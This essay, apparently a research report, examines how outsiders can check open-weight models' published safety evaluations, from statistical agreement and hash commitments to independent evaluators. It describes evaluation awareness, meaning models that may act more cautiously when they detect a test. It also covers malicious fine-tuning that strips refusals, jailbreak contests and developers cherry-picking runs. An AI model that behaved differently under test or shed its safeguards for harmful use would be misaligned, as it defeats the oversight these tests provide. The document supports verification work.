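| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |

The gap between 93.3% and 80.0% is four questions out of 30. Microsoft found the cause on Azure, where old software had ignored the requested reasoning effort and run every question at medium. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its much lower score. A safety tester who used that service would have learned little about the weights OpenAI published.

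Developers have begun to publish tools that catch such faults. OpenAI added a compatibility test for gpt-oss. Moonshot's verifier first checks that a host applies the right settings, then runs benchmarks chosen to expose particular errors. The benchmarks include mathematics problems with long answers, because short ones may not reveal damage caused by compression. Running the full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, which is affordable for a research group but not for most individuals.

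### Running and marking the test

The outsider then needs the same version of the test, because the makers of these tests revise them. Meta doesn't say in Glimmer's card how many questions its version of the VCT had. SecureBio's original version had 322, while the version in the earlier table has 279, of which 107 need no images.

The rules for refusals, abstentions and repeated attempts have to match too, since developers such as Meta and Reflection AI don't treat refusals alike.

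Marking software for multiple-choice tests has to find the model's choice in its answer. If it expects a single letter and the model writes a sentence, it may count a right answer as wrong. For written answers, the outsider needs the same marking scheme and judge as the original test. The judge is usually another language model. An open-weight judge is better for this purpose because its owner can't update or withdraw it. The outsider should keep all the answers so that others can mark them again.

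### How close the scores should be

Glimmer scored 37.0% on the VCT. If Meta used the version with 322 questions, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary by chance, is

SE = √(0.37 × 0.63 / 322) = 0.027

The 95% interval is 1.96 times this on either side, or 37.0% plus or minus 5.3 points. Gemma 4's score of 43.5% lies just outside that range, but Gemma's score is uncertain too. If two models score p₁ and p₂ on n questions, the standard error of the gap combines both:

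SE of gap = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The gap between Glimmer and Gemma is 6.5 points, with a standard error of 3.9 points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.1 to 14.1, which includes zero, so the gap could be due to chance. The table shows the same calculation for each possible version of the test.

| Questions | Glimmer's score | Gemma 4's lead | Kimi K3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 | 37.0% ± 5.3 | 6.5 (−1.1 to 14.1) | 11.0 (3.4 to 18.6) |
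| 279 | 37.0% ± 5.7 | 6.5 (−1.6 to 14.6) | 11.0 (2.8 to 19.2) |
| 107 (text only) | 37.0% ± 9.1 | 6.5 (−6.6 to 19.6) | 11.0 (−2.2 to 24.2) |

Kimi K3's lead is clearly real if Meta used either full version of the VCT, but not if it used only the text questions. Whether the VCT supports Meta's claim that Glimmer is less capable than larger models therefore depends on how many questions Meta used.

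These intervals treat the two models' results as unrelated, but both models answered the same questions. Someone with both sets of weights can compare the answers one by one, which is often more precise. Suppose Gemma alone is right on 41 of 322 questions and Glimmer alone on 20. The gap is still 6.5 points, but its interval narrows to between 1.8 and 11.2 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain Gemma's lead. Readers of the card can't do this calculation because Meta publishes only the totals.

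Checking a developer's score is a different problem, because the model and the questions are both the same. Only the random choice of words should differ between the two runs. If pᵢ is the model's chance of getting question i right, the standard error of one run is

SE of one run = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n

A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, adds nothing to this sum. For example, a model might always get 64 of the 322 questions right, always get 148 wrong, and have an even chance on the other 110. It would score 37% on average, with a standard error of 1.6 points per run. Two runs with the same set-up should usually agree to within 4.5 points. If each party averages ten runs, the two averages should usually agree to within 1.4 points, and a three-point gap would suggest that the set-ups differ.

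Even expert testers don't always agree that closely. CAISI's July assessment scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. About two weeks later, CAISI published a joint assessment with the UK's AI Security Institute that gave the same model 24%, or 24.4% according to The Decoder. The difference is probably too large to be chance if both runs had similar standard errors, and the second assessment doesn't explain it. An outsider who gets 21% where a developer reports 24% should therefore check for differences in scaffold or budget before accusing the developer of misreporting.

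If the scores match, the outsider has good evidence that the developer reported the result accurately, but the match doesn't show whether the developer ran the test before release.

### Matching scores that mislead

Two testers can also agree because they share an error.

One such error is contamination, where the test's questions or answers were in the model's training data. A model that has memorised the answers will score well for the developer and for everyone who repeats the test. Outsiders can reword the questions and see whether the score drops. They can also use the weights to compare the probability the model assigns to each question's exact text with the probability it assigns to a reworded version. A much higher probability for the exact text suggests memorisation.

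Evaluators can also check results with a new private test, such as CAISI's PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by 12 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 19 on PortBench. The wider gap on PortBench could be due to contamination of the public test, or to PortBench being better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

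A shared judge can also mislead, because both testers will report the same inflated score if it marks confident nonsense as correct. The best check is to have experts mark a random sample of the answers. A cheaper one is to mark all the answers again with a different judge.

A harder problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves more cautiously in tests than in ordinary use, both the developer and an outside tester could miss a dangerous ability. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looked for signs of this awareness in 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers used simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a prompt resembled a test or ordinary use. The probes generally worked better on larger models.

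This is weaker evidence than the title implies. The researchers left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the main analysis because of anomalous results, and those models didn't follow the trend with size. They also measured the trend using each model's best-performing layer, which favours large models because they usually have more layers to choose from. And a model can contain information that distinguishes tests from ordinary use without acting on it.

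When the researchers tried three chat templates on gpt-oss-20b, the signal that the model recognised a test was much stronger with the default template. Someone who repeats a test with a different template might therefore change how readily the model recognises the test, as well as how well it answers.

Outsiders can rewrite a test to look like ordinary use and see whether the model's behaviour changes. With open weights, they can also adjust the model's internal activity, which they can't do with a hosted model. Earlier research found that such adjustments can strengthen or weaken a model's awareness of being tested.

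### Llama 4 on LMArena

A developer can also test one model and publish another. LMArena is a website that rates models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for Maverick. According to *The Llama 4 Herd*, that rating belonged to an "experimental chat" version.

Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation and did not publish its weights. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and later added the public version, which ranked far lower. Meta had labelled the tested version "experimental", so its claim was literally true, but many readers assumed they could download the model that had earned that rating.

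LMArena measures popularity rather than danger, and nobody has shown that Meta also used a different version of its model for safety tests. But a safety claim could be meaningless if the developer tested one version and published another. If the published version were less cautious, an outsider might notice different refusal rates. If it refused just as often but had received more training in biology, only repeating the capability test would reveal the difference. An outsider who finds a mismatch can't tell whether the developer misreported the score or tested other weights, unless the developer recorded a hash of the weights it tested.

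### Independent evaluations

Most published outside evaluations of a model run different tests instead of repeating the developer's hazard test. Their results can support or undermine the developer's conclusion but can't confirm the score the developer reported.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, finished 22 days after Z.AI released the weights, is among the most thorough. Z.AI had reported no results on cyber or safeguard benchmarks, so CAISI had none to check and produced its own. It found the model's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* placed it in the same range, and so did the UK institute's tests of narrow skills. This agreement is better evidence than any one of the scores because the three groups used largely different tasks.

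To combine results from many tests, CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI scales its charts so that a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time. The method lets CAISI compare models that didn't all take the same tests, but it reduces ability to one number, even though a model can be strong at exploits and weak at long attacks.

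CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's refusals. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for working exploits without stating one. Among the models CAISI tested, it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models but less often than the other Chinese models.

The safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI's findings are compatible with CAISI's if SaferAI's tasks, like those in ExploitBench, had no stated malicious purpose. Developers and critics could each support their own view of whether GLM-5.2 refuses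 by citing only CAISI's 30 requests or only SaferAI's tasks.

CAISI has also evaluated several DeepSeek and Kimi models. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI again used the developer's settings and reproduced its GPQA Diamond score before running other tests. The model looked better on the evaluations DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's, which put it about eight months behind the leading US models. Since the GPQA score matched, the difference probably comes more from the choice of tests than from false reporting. In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release.

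As part of the US Department of Commerce, CAISI has its own interests. When it announced its earlier report on DeepSeek, it warned of risks to US developers, consumers and national security. Anyone who suspects bias can repeat CAISI's public benchmarks on the same weights, but not its private ones.

Kimi K3 is a special case because the two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the planned release. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never reached the final stage, running any code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models reached that stage for 20 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, against 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the attack in one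 of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%.

An outsider could now run ExploitBench on K3's weights to check whether the published model performs like the one the institutes tested. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Anzen Research, so the weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. Most people will have to use a host, which brings back the problems that gpt-oss-120b had. In Anzen's small audit of K3, some results changed several-fold between two configurations, and Anzen warns that some of its refusal figures partly measure the provider's behaviour.

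The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security company Gray Swan, covers far more models. On 2 December 2026 it had reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks. Its chemical and biological benchmarks, each run on 54 models, measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For OpenAI's hosted GPT-6.2 Astra, the figures were 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones.

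Gray Swan also runs public contests. In one that ended on 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. With samples this large, chance explains little of that gap, though the participants' skill and choice of targets could still affect it.

The tracker is a good source for comparing refusals because one company, Gray Swan, tests every model and chooses the questions itself. But it can't confirm a developer's score on WMDP or the VCT, since its chemical and biological benchmarks measure safeguards, not knowledge. Gray Swan also keeps its questions private, so outsiders can't repeat its tests.

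## Testing weights after their safeguards are removed

Gray Swan's figures are for models as their developers released them, with the trained refusals intact. Users can remove those refusals from an open-weight model, so a high refusal score does not establish an upper limit on the help the model could give.

### Refusals and ability

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on a set of long written questions about making biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while a copy that OpenAI had trained to be harmful scored above the human expert level of about 20%.

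Suppose that a model is able to answer a share c of harmful questions correctly and refuses a share r of them, and that its refusals don't depend on what it knows. Then

Share answered correctly = c × (1 − r)

A model that could correctly answer 40% of the questions but refuses 99% of them gives correct answers to only 0.4%. A weaker model that could correctly answer 5% but refuses half gives correct answers to 2.5%, so the weaker model looks more dangerous. Once somebody removes the refusals, the first model correctly answers 40% and the second 5%.

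*The Safety Gap Toolkit* uses the term "safety gap" for the difference that removing safeguards makes, which is c × r in this formula. It measured the gap in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and found that it widened with size. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that larger models know more, so the gap grows even if the refusal rate stays the same.

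Researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, tested 21 popular open-weight models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one, according to the university's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale for harm’* (2026).

Most would-be attackers don't know how to retrain a model, but they can download a version that somebody else has altered, so a developer can't ignore the removal of safeguards.

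### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Malicious fine-tuning is further training that makes a model comply with harmful requests or become better at harmful tasks. OpenAI's researchers did this to gpt-oss-120b and described the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which OpenAI published the same day as the model card.

OpenAI's researchers imagined a skilled attacker with good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, who could improve gpt-oss but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They first made a version that refused almost no harmful requests and kept its general abilities, then trained for biology and for cyber-offence. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and they didn't expect a little more training to change that.

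For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser while answering specialist questions. They gave it extra practice at finding faults in laboratory protocols, where it was furthest behind human experts. They compared the trained model with a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 that didn't refuse, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open models | Against human experts |
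|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | Worse | Too close to separate | Better (experts about 20%) |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek | Below the median expert (42%) |
| TroubleshootingBench, faults in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better | Below a strong expert (36.4%) |

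SecureBio's tests, including the HPCT, MBCT and VCT, gave similar results. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek with a browser.

For cyber-offence, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles in a coding environment with a command line, hacking tools and a browser. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. Training raised the model's score on that test by less than the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. No model completed an attack unaided on any of the five simulated networks.

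The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so refusals had not been hiding any hacking ability. The browser hardly helped, since the trained model made no attempt to use it 74% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as bad time management, clumsy tool use and giving up too early.

The researchers also estimated what persistence could achieve. They adapted the formula for repeated attempts, because a model that has failed once often fails again in the same way:

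pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α measures how much each new attempt adds. Attempts are independent when α is 1, but when α is 0.5, 100 attempts have only the same chance of success as ten independent ones. From the scores they had, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for an attacker working in private, but probably not on a live network.

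OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because it concluded that the altered model was generally less capable than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its "High" level, and that gpt-oss would add only a little to the biological abilities of existing open models.

The model card and the study differ in some details. In the card, OpenAI reports that o3 was still the best model on the practical-knowledge test, but in the study the altered gpt-oss leads by a point. According to the card, no model solved a simulated network even with hints, while the study implies that hints sometimes worked. The results come from slightly different checkpoints, which may explain the discrepancies. Neither discrepancy changes the conclusions, but an outsider trying to reproduce the results would need to know which document to match.

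### What the release decision depended on

OpenAI can claim to have tried harder than almost any attacker would. It used its best in-house training methods, and some of the training material took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. Several other methods of improving the model's performance on cyber tasks added no more than four percentage points.

The researchers also report that their training sets were small and contained no undiscovered flaws in real software, that their scaffolds were simple, and that they didn't put the model through another large round of training on biology texts. Better scaffolds can raise the scores of the same weights, so a worst case from August 2025 is only the worst that one good team could produce at the time.

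The study also left out richer actors. One of its outside reviewers, the non-profit AI evaluator METR (2025), gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains a model and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

It is harder to judge whether the altered model was really below "High", because OpenAI hasn't published the criteria. It told METR that it has internal thresholds, set in advance, and that it also considers threat models and safeguards, which is a fair reason not to base the rating on one score. But o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so the rating probably depended heavily on the model's weakness at troubleshooting protocols. Readers can't tell how much the model would have had to improve at this for the rating to change.

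OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models depended on timing. DeepSeek R1-0528 was the main rival when testing began, and Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while the tests were under way. A few weeks earlier, with only DeepSeek to compare against, OpenAI would have found it harder to say that gpt-oss didn't advance the frontier.

OpenAI argues that the right models to compare are those available at the time, because an attacker chooses from them. It also gave its own model harmful training and a browser but gave most rivals neither, so if a rival still comes close, its true worst case is probably higher than its score suggests. I find no good rebuttal to this argument for a single release, though OpenAI's wording is a little too strong. In the card's introduction, OpenAI writes that existing models nearly matched the *altered* gpt-oss on most tests. In the study, the near-match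 is with the *released* gpt-oss without a browser, which is an easier standard to meet. On TroubleshootingBench, both versions clearly beat every open rival.

Open models such as Kimi K3 have since moved well ahead, so a developer releasing weights now can't reuse OpenAI's comparison.

OpenAI also assumed that a small addition to existing open capability is acceptable. Suppose experts score 50% on a test and the best open model scores 30%. If each new release adds three points, which is less than the margin of error, the seventh will score 51%. Each developer could still truthfully say that its model didn't significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI's researchers warn of this problem and want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

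The case for accepting small additions is that holding back one model doesn't remove the others, while publishing it has benefits. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, argues that open weights let many more people find weaknesses and develop safeguards. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in wide use of AI models, but the benefit is real, and it includes letting outsiders repeat safety tests. A fixed limit on absolute capability would let developers keep this benefit and stop the slow drift. OpenAI had such a limit, called "High", but outsiders have little assurance that a limit they can't see will stay where it is.

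### How rare such tests are

Few other developers seem to test this way. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing evaluation practice was meant for closed models and misses the particular risks of open weights. They propose four approaches for those risks, labelled PE1 to PE4. Their review for the research organisation RAND covered 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none, so a single unusually strict requirement can't explain the result.

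Casper and colleagues found a similar result in their survey of ten model families, where only gpt-oss had reported tests on altered weights. The two reviews aren't fully independent, because Stephen Casper worked on both. The August 2026 version of his group's survey still uses a selection of models from October 2025, so it can't show whether practice has improved since then.

That paper mainly sets out 16 unsolved technical problems, four of them about testing altered weights. Casper and colleagues want common methods for these tests, a better idea of which alterations reveal the worst case, a way to tell necessary attacks from redundant ones, and an efficient way to test thousands of models. Most research so far has studied only further training, although other changes, including ordinary compression, can also weaken safety. Until testers agree on a method, a developer can choose to test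 an alteration that its model happens to withstand.

### Filtering the training data

Removing a model's refusals is dangerous only if the model can then produce harmful output. Some developers therefore try to keep hazardous knowledge out of the weights by filtering the text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

The best evidence for this comes from a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien and others, which Casper and colleagues summarise. Filtering the training data took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model and greatly reduced the model's knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. Filtered models have resisted thousands of steps of later harmful training, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining have lasted at most several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. In his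 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper puts the improvement from better training data at about tenfold. He and O'Brien collaborated on the filtering study, but other groups have also reported successes.

OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It filtered hazardous material from the gpt-oss training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To see whether this had helped, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini after removing o4-mini's refusals. OpenAI had not cut the biology data in this way for o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability. The two models did about equally well on biology.

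This comparison is weak evidence against filtering. Halving the biology text is very different from removing the subject, because half the textbooks on virology will still contain most of the important facts. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison wasn't controlled. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter a lot, but they can't compare filters properly because developers rarely report in their model cards how much text they removed.

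Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science. It works less well for narrow topics or for general habits such as refusing harmful requests, and nobody knows whether it can remove offensive hacking skills without also removing defensive ones. Filtering also can't stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge. O'Brien's filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a relevant paper or textbook, and a model with a browser might find one itself.

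An outsider can partly check a claim about filtering, because missing knowledge should lower scores on a capability test. For example, Muse Glimmer's 86.5% on WMDP biology is strong evidence that any filter Meta used did not remove the knowledge this test covers. If a model scores low, the tester also has to check whether the score stays low after further training.

### Claims of durable safeguards

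Developers can also train a model to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues surveyed ten language-model families and found no report of such training for any of them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists GLM-4.6 and the Qwen3 family among the open models with no tamper-resistant safeguards.

Researchers' claims of resistance often weaken when others test them. Casper and colleagues note that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while outside attackers have needed no more than several hundred training steps to overcome the defences. Part of this gap may come from the units, because each step usually uses a batch of examples. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps use 9,600 examples, so the same model could resist 5,000 examples and still fail after 300 steps.

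A safeguard that withstands one way of altering the weights can fail against another, or against the same one with different settings. If nine of ten attacks fail, an average makes the safeguard look strong, but an attacker needs only the one that works. The developer should therefore report the result of the most successful attack.

Even an honestly reported number of training steps can sound more reassuring than it is. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data may be a bigger obstacle, but nobody knows how much bigger. Some longer-lasting defences also damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which gives developers a reason not to use them.

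To show that the extra safety training in the open version of Muse Spark hinders an attacker, Meta would have to report which attacks it tried, how much training each used, and how capable the model was afterwards.

### What a card would have to state

An outsider who wants to repeat a test on altered weights needs more information than for an ordinary test, because they have to make the altered model first. The developer would have to state:

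- which weights it started from, with a hash, and whether they are the ones it released,
- whether it only removed refusals or also trained the model to be better at harmful tasks,
- how much computing time and how many training steps and examples it used, and how many different alterations it tried,
- the refusal rate and the scores on a general test, such as GPQA Diamond, before and after,
- the hazard tests, tools and number of attempts, and whether the comparison models received the same treatment,
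- what result would have stopped the release.

The general test shows whether removing the safeguards also damaged the model. If a model's GPQA score falls from 80% to 50%, the model has been damaged, and a low score on a biology test afterwards is weak evidence of what a more careful attacker could achieve.

The developer shouldn't publish the harmful training data or the exact settings, since these would save an attacker most of the work. Outsiders can therefore repeat the test only approximately, by altering the model themselves on a similar budget. As with ordinary repeats, a higher score than the developer's would be more informative than a lower one, because a lower score may only mean that the outsiders were less skilled. Repeating the whole gpt-oss study would also cost far more than most research groups can afford.

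Publishing the altered model would let others repeat the tests, but it would also give everyone a model that the developer had paid to train in harmful skills, and the developer could never take it back. People soon make and share versions of popular models that don't refuse, but most of them have neither the data nor the money to add training in biology or hacking. OpenAI kept its altered versions of gpt-oss private partly for this reason, and described its methods only in outline.

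A developer can instead let a vetted body test the altered model on secure computers, and can publish a hash of its weights in the model card. The hash reveals nothing about how to make the altered model, but it would let a second body, perhaps years later, confirm that it was testing the same weights.

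## Evidence that a test was run before release

A hash identifies the tested weights but doesn't show when the test was run. Evidence of the date has to come from before the release, either from an outsider who took part in the testing or from a record that the developer could not have made afterwards.

### What outside evaluators need

An outside evaluator can confirm only what it had the access and time to see, and readers learn what it found only if it is free to publish. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, released a standard on these conditions at its public launch, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives the standard's title as "AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations" and dates version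 1 to 4 December 2025.

SecureBio helped to write AEF-1 and explains how it applies the standard to its own assessments:

- **Access.** SecureBio tests a version as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools, settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety training or filters.
- **Time.** It reports how long it had the model, and says so if its access was too limited to support a judgement.
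- **Money.** It charges some companies for the cost of an assessment and takes nothing from others. It discloses which, and never accepts payment that depends on the result.
- **Independence.** It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. The developer sees the report before publication and can mark business secrets for removal, but can't remove a result because it is unfavourable.
- **Publication.** It reports the tests, settings and results, and says whether anything it withheld affects the conclusions.

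SecureBio also has to protect its questions, because a developer that learned them before release could still train the model on them. It doesn't give developers the answers, and it reports only overall scores, so they can't tell which questions the model got wrong. It keeps some questions entirely private. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the private ones, the shared ones may have leaked.

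A fixed fee doesn't remove every conflict of interest, since an evaluator may want the developer to hire it again. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, has suggested that developers could pay for audits without choosing the auditor. Philanthropy can also fund evaluations, as it does for RAND's *Canary*, a project with the evaluator METR to test models before release.

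Some evaluators want outside review to start during training. MINT Research reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposed in July 2026 that outsiders examine intermediate checkpoints, training data and the developer's response to warning signs. Outsiders can't reconstruct any of this from the published weights, so a developer who wants it checked has to give them access during training.

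If a model card names an outside evaluator, readers can ask that evaluator about the testing, but the name alone is weak evidence. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had.

### The outside review of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, to review its study of harmful training. It gave them an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the data and methods, and held a one-hour question session. The reviewers mainly examined OpenAI's methods rather than repeating its work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure to do this kind of training.

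This is a good reason for OpenAI to make the altered model itself, but not for it to do all the testing. SecureBio tested an altered version of gpt-oss-120b using question sets, longer biological design tasks and manual attempts to get harmful help from it.

SecureBio can provide better evidence than METR of when OpenAI tested gpt-oss. The early results METR received came from o4-mini, a hosted model on which OpenAI had tried out its method. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the reviewers' advice, and METR later read the results in the published paper. METR can therefore confirm that the method existed before release and that OpenAI sought advice on it, but it didn't observe the final tests.

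SecureBio's choice of comparison model is also consistent with testing before the release on 5 August. It used DeepSeek R1-0528 rather than Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out in July 2025. However, a developer inventing the test later could have chosen the same one.

METR's review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or efforts to draw out the model's abilities, and could be carried out within 14 business days. It didn't ask METR whether it should release the weights. The table gives the main recommendations from all the reviewers and OpenAI's responses.

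| Recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check the ProtocolQA results more carefully | Adopted: checked that the model never refused, and added a similar test with unpublished protocols |
| Train the model on material closer to ProtocolQA | Adopted: added protocols containing deliberate errors |
| Separate refusals from wrong answers | Adopted: reported refusal rates before and after harmful training |
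| Show how scores change with more attempts | Adopted: added graphs |
| Update the virology test | Adopted: used the final 322-question version |
| Publish clear criteria for the "High" level | Disputed: OpenAI lists this as adopted, METR as only partly addressed |
| Use stronger scaffolds in all the tests | Declined: OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain |
| Remove ProtocolQA from the criteria for "High" | Declined: OpenAI thought the test gave evidence that no other test did |
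| Compare gpt-oss with closed models, counting their refusals as zero | Declined: closed models rarely refused most of the test tasks anyway |

OpenAI reports that it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. METR made 17 of the 22. It says OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of those 17, but METR's table adds up to eight. The recommendation on criteria probably accounts for the difference.

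The request to remove ProtocolQA could have affected the rating, because o3 had already beaten the experts on the other original biology tests. Without ProtocolQA, OpenAI would have had to rely much more on its new troubleshooting test to argue that gpt-oss was below "High".

The dispute over criteria is public because METR published its own account in October 2025, 11 weeks after the release, under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval. OpenAI asked for one material change. It wanted METR's discussion of the criteria to leave out differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, because it treats early drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but the removed passage was about what OpenAI had written before release, which nobody can recover from the weights.

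OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with outside testers. These require testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing results from an unreleased model, but one extract exempts non-commercial research results from a publicly available version. A tester could therefore rerun a test on published weights and report the result without approval, but would still need approval to publish the earlier result, which shows that the test took place before release. These terms also seem hard to reconcile with SecureBio's rule that developers can't remove unfavourable results, although OpenAI calls the extracts illustrative, and SecureBio may have agreed different terms.

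### Other open-weight releases

The clearest evidence that an open-weight model was tested before release concerns Kimi K3. The UK and US government institutes published their joint cyber assessment four days before Moonshot AI planned to release the weights, so the evidence for the date doesn't rely on Moonshot's own claims.

But the assessment doesn't show that Moonshot ran any tests itself, or that anyone tested K3 for biological weapons or child safety before release. It also can't show by itself that the institutes tested the weights Moonshot later published, though a hash of the tested files would settle that.

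Z.AI gives outsiders less evidence. It says that vetted security partners had access to GLM-5.3 before its public release, but that doesn't show they completed a test. To confirm that they did, readers need a published result or at least a statement from the partners.

### Hash commitments

A developer can also create evidence of the date without an outside evaluator. In a hash commitment, it publishes a hash of its test records before release and reveals the records themselves later, if necessary only to an auditor. The procedure has six steps:

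1. The developer fixes the checkpoint, questions, marking code and settings, and writes down what result would stop the release.
2. It runs the test and saves every answer along with the scores.
3. It calculates a hash of each file, then combines these into a single hash.
4. It has an independent timestamping service sign the combined hash, or publishes it in a public log that nobody can edit. The developer's own website or code repository isn't enough, because the developer can change the dates there.
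5. It releases the weights together with the list of hashes. Anyone can hash the downloaded weights and compare the result with the list.
6. It gives the remaining files to an auditor, who hashes them and checks that they match too.

In symbols, if H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data together, then

hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ fileᵢ)

C = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ hₙ)

The developer has C timestamped before release. Each rᵢ is a long random string that prevents guessing. Without it, if a file held only a percentage score to one decimal place, someone could find the score by hashing all 1,001 possibilities, which takes less than a second. The weights don't need a random string, since the developer is about to publish them. The developer can reveal one file and keep the others secret, for instance by publishing the marking code but showing hazardous questions only to the auditor.

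If everything matches, the records existed by the date of the timestamp and nobody has changed them since. Anyone can check the part of the record that covers the weights, because the weights are public.

This public check works only if the developer tested exactly the files it released. For example, the hash of the near-final gpt-oss-120b checkpoint used in OpenAI's study wouldn't match the hash of the released model. Compressing the weights or saving them in another format also changes the hash. In these cases, the developer has to keep the tested weights for the auditor.

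A developer can still invent results and commit to them. An auditor can catch this by rerunning the committed test on the published weights. If the results file contains only a score, the developer may have guessed it, but a file with thousands of complete answers is much harder to fake. The auditor can calculate how probable each saved answer is under the published model, and text from a different source would usually be improbable. A timestamp and a successful rerun together are strong evidence that the developer ran the test before release.

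They don't show that the developer kept its unfavourable runs. MINT Research cites a study that counted 27 private versions of Meta's models on the LMArena website before Llama 4's release. A developer could similarly run a hazard test 20 times and commit only to the lowest score. If scores vary from run to run with a standard error of 1.6 points, as in the earlier example, the lowest of 20 would typically be about three points below the average. The developer could lower the score much further by choosing among different scaffolds or checkpoints.

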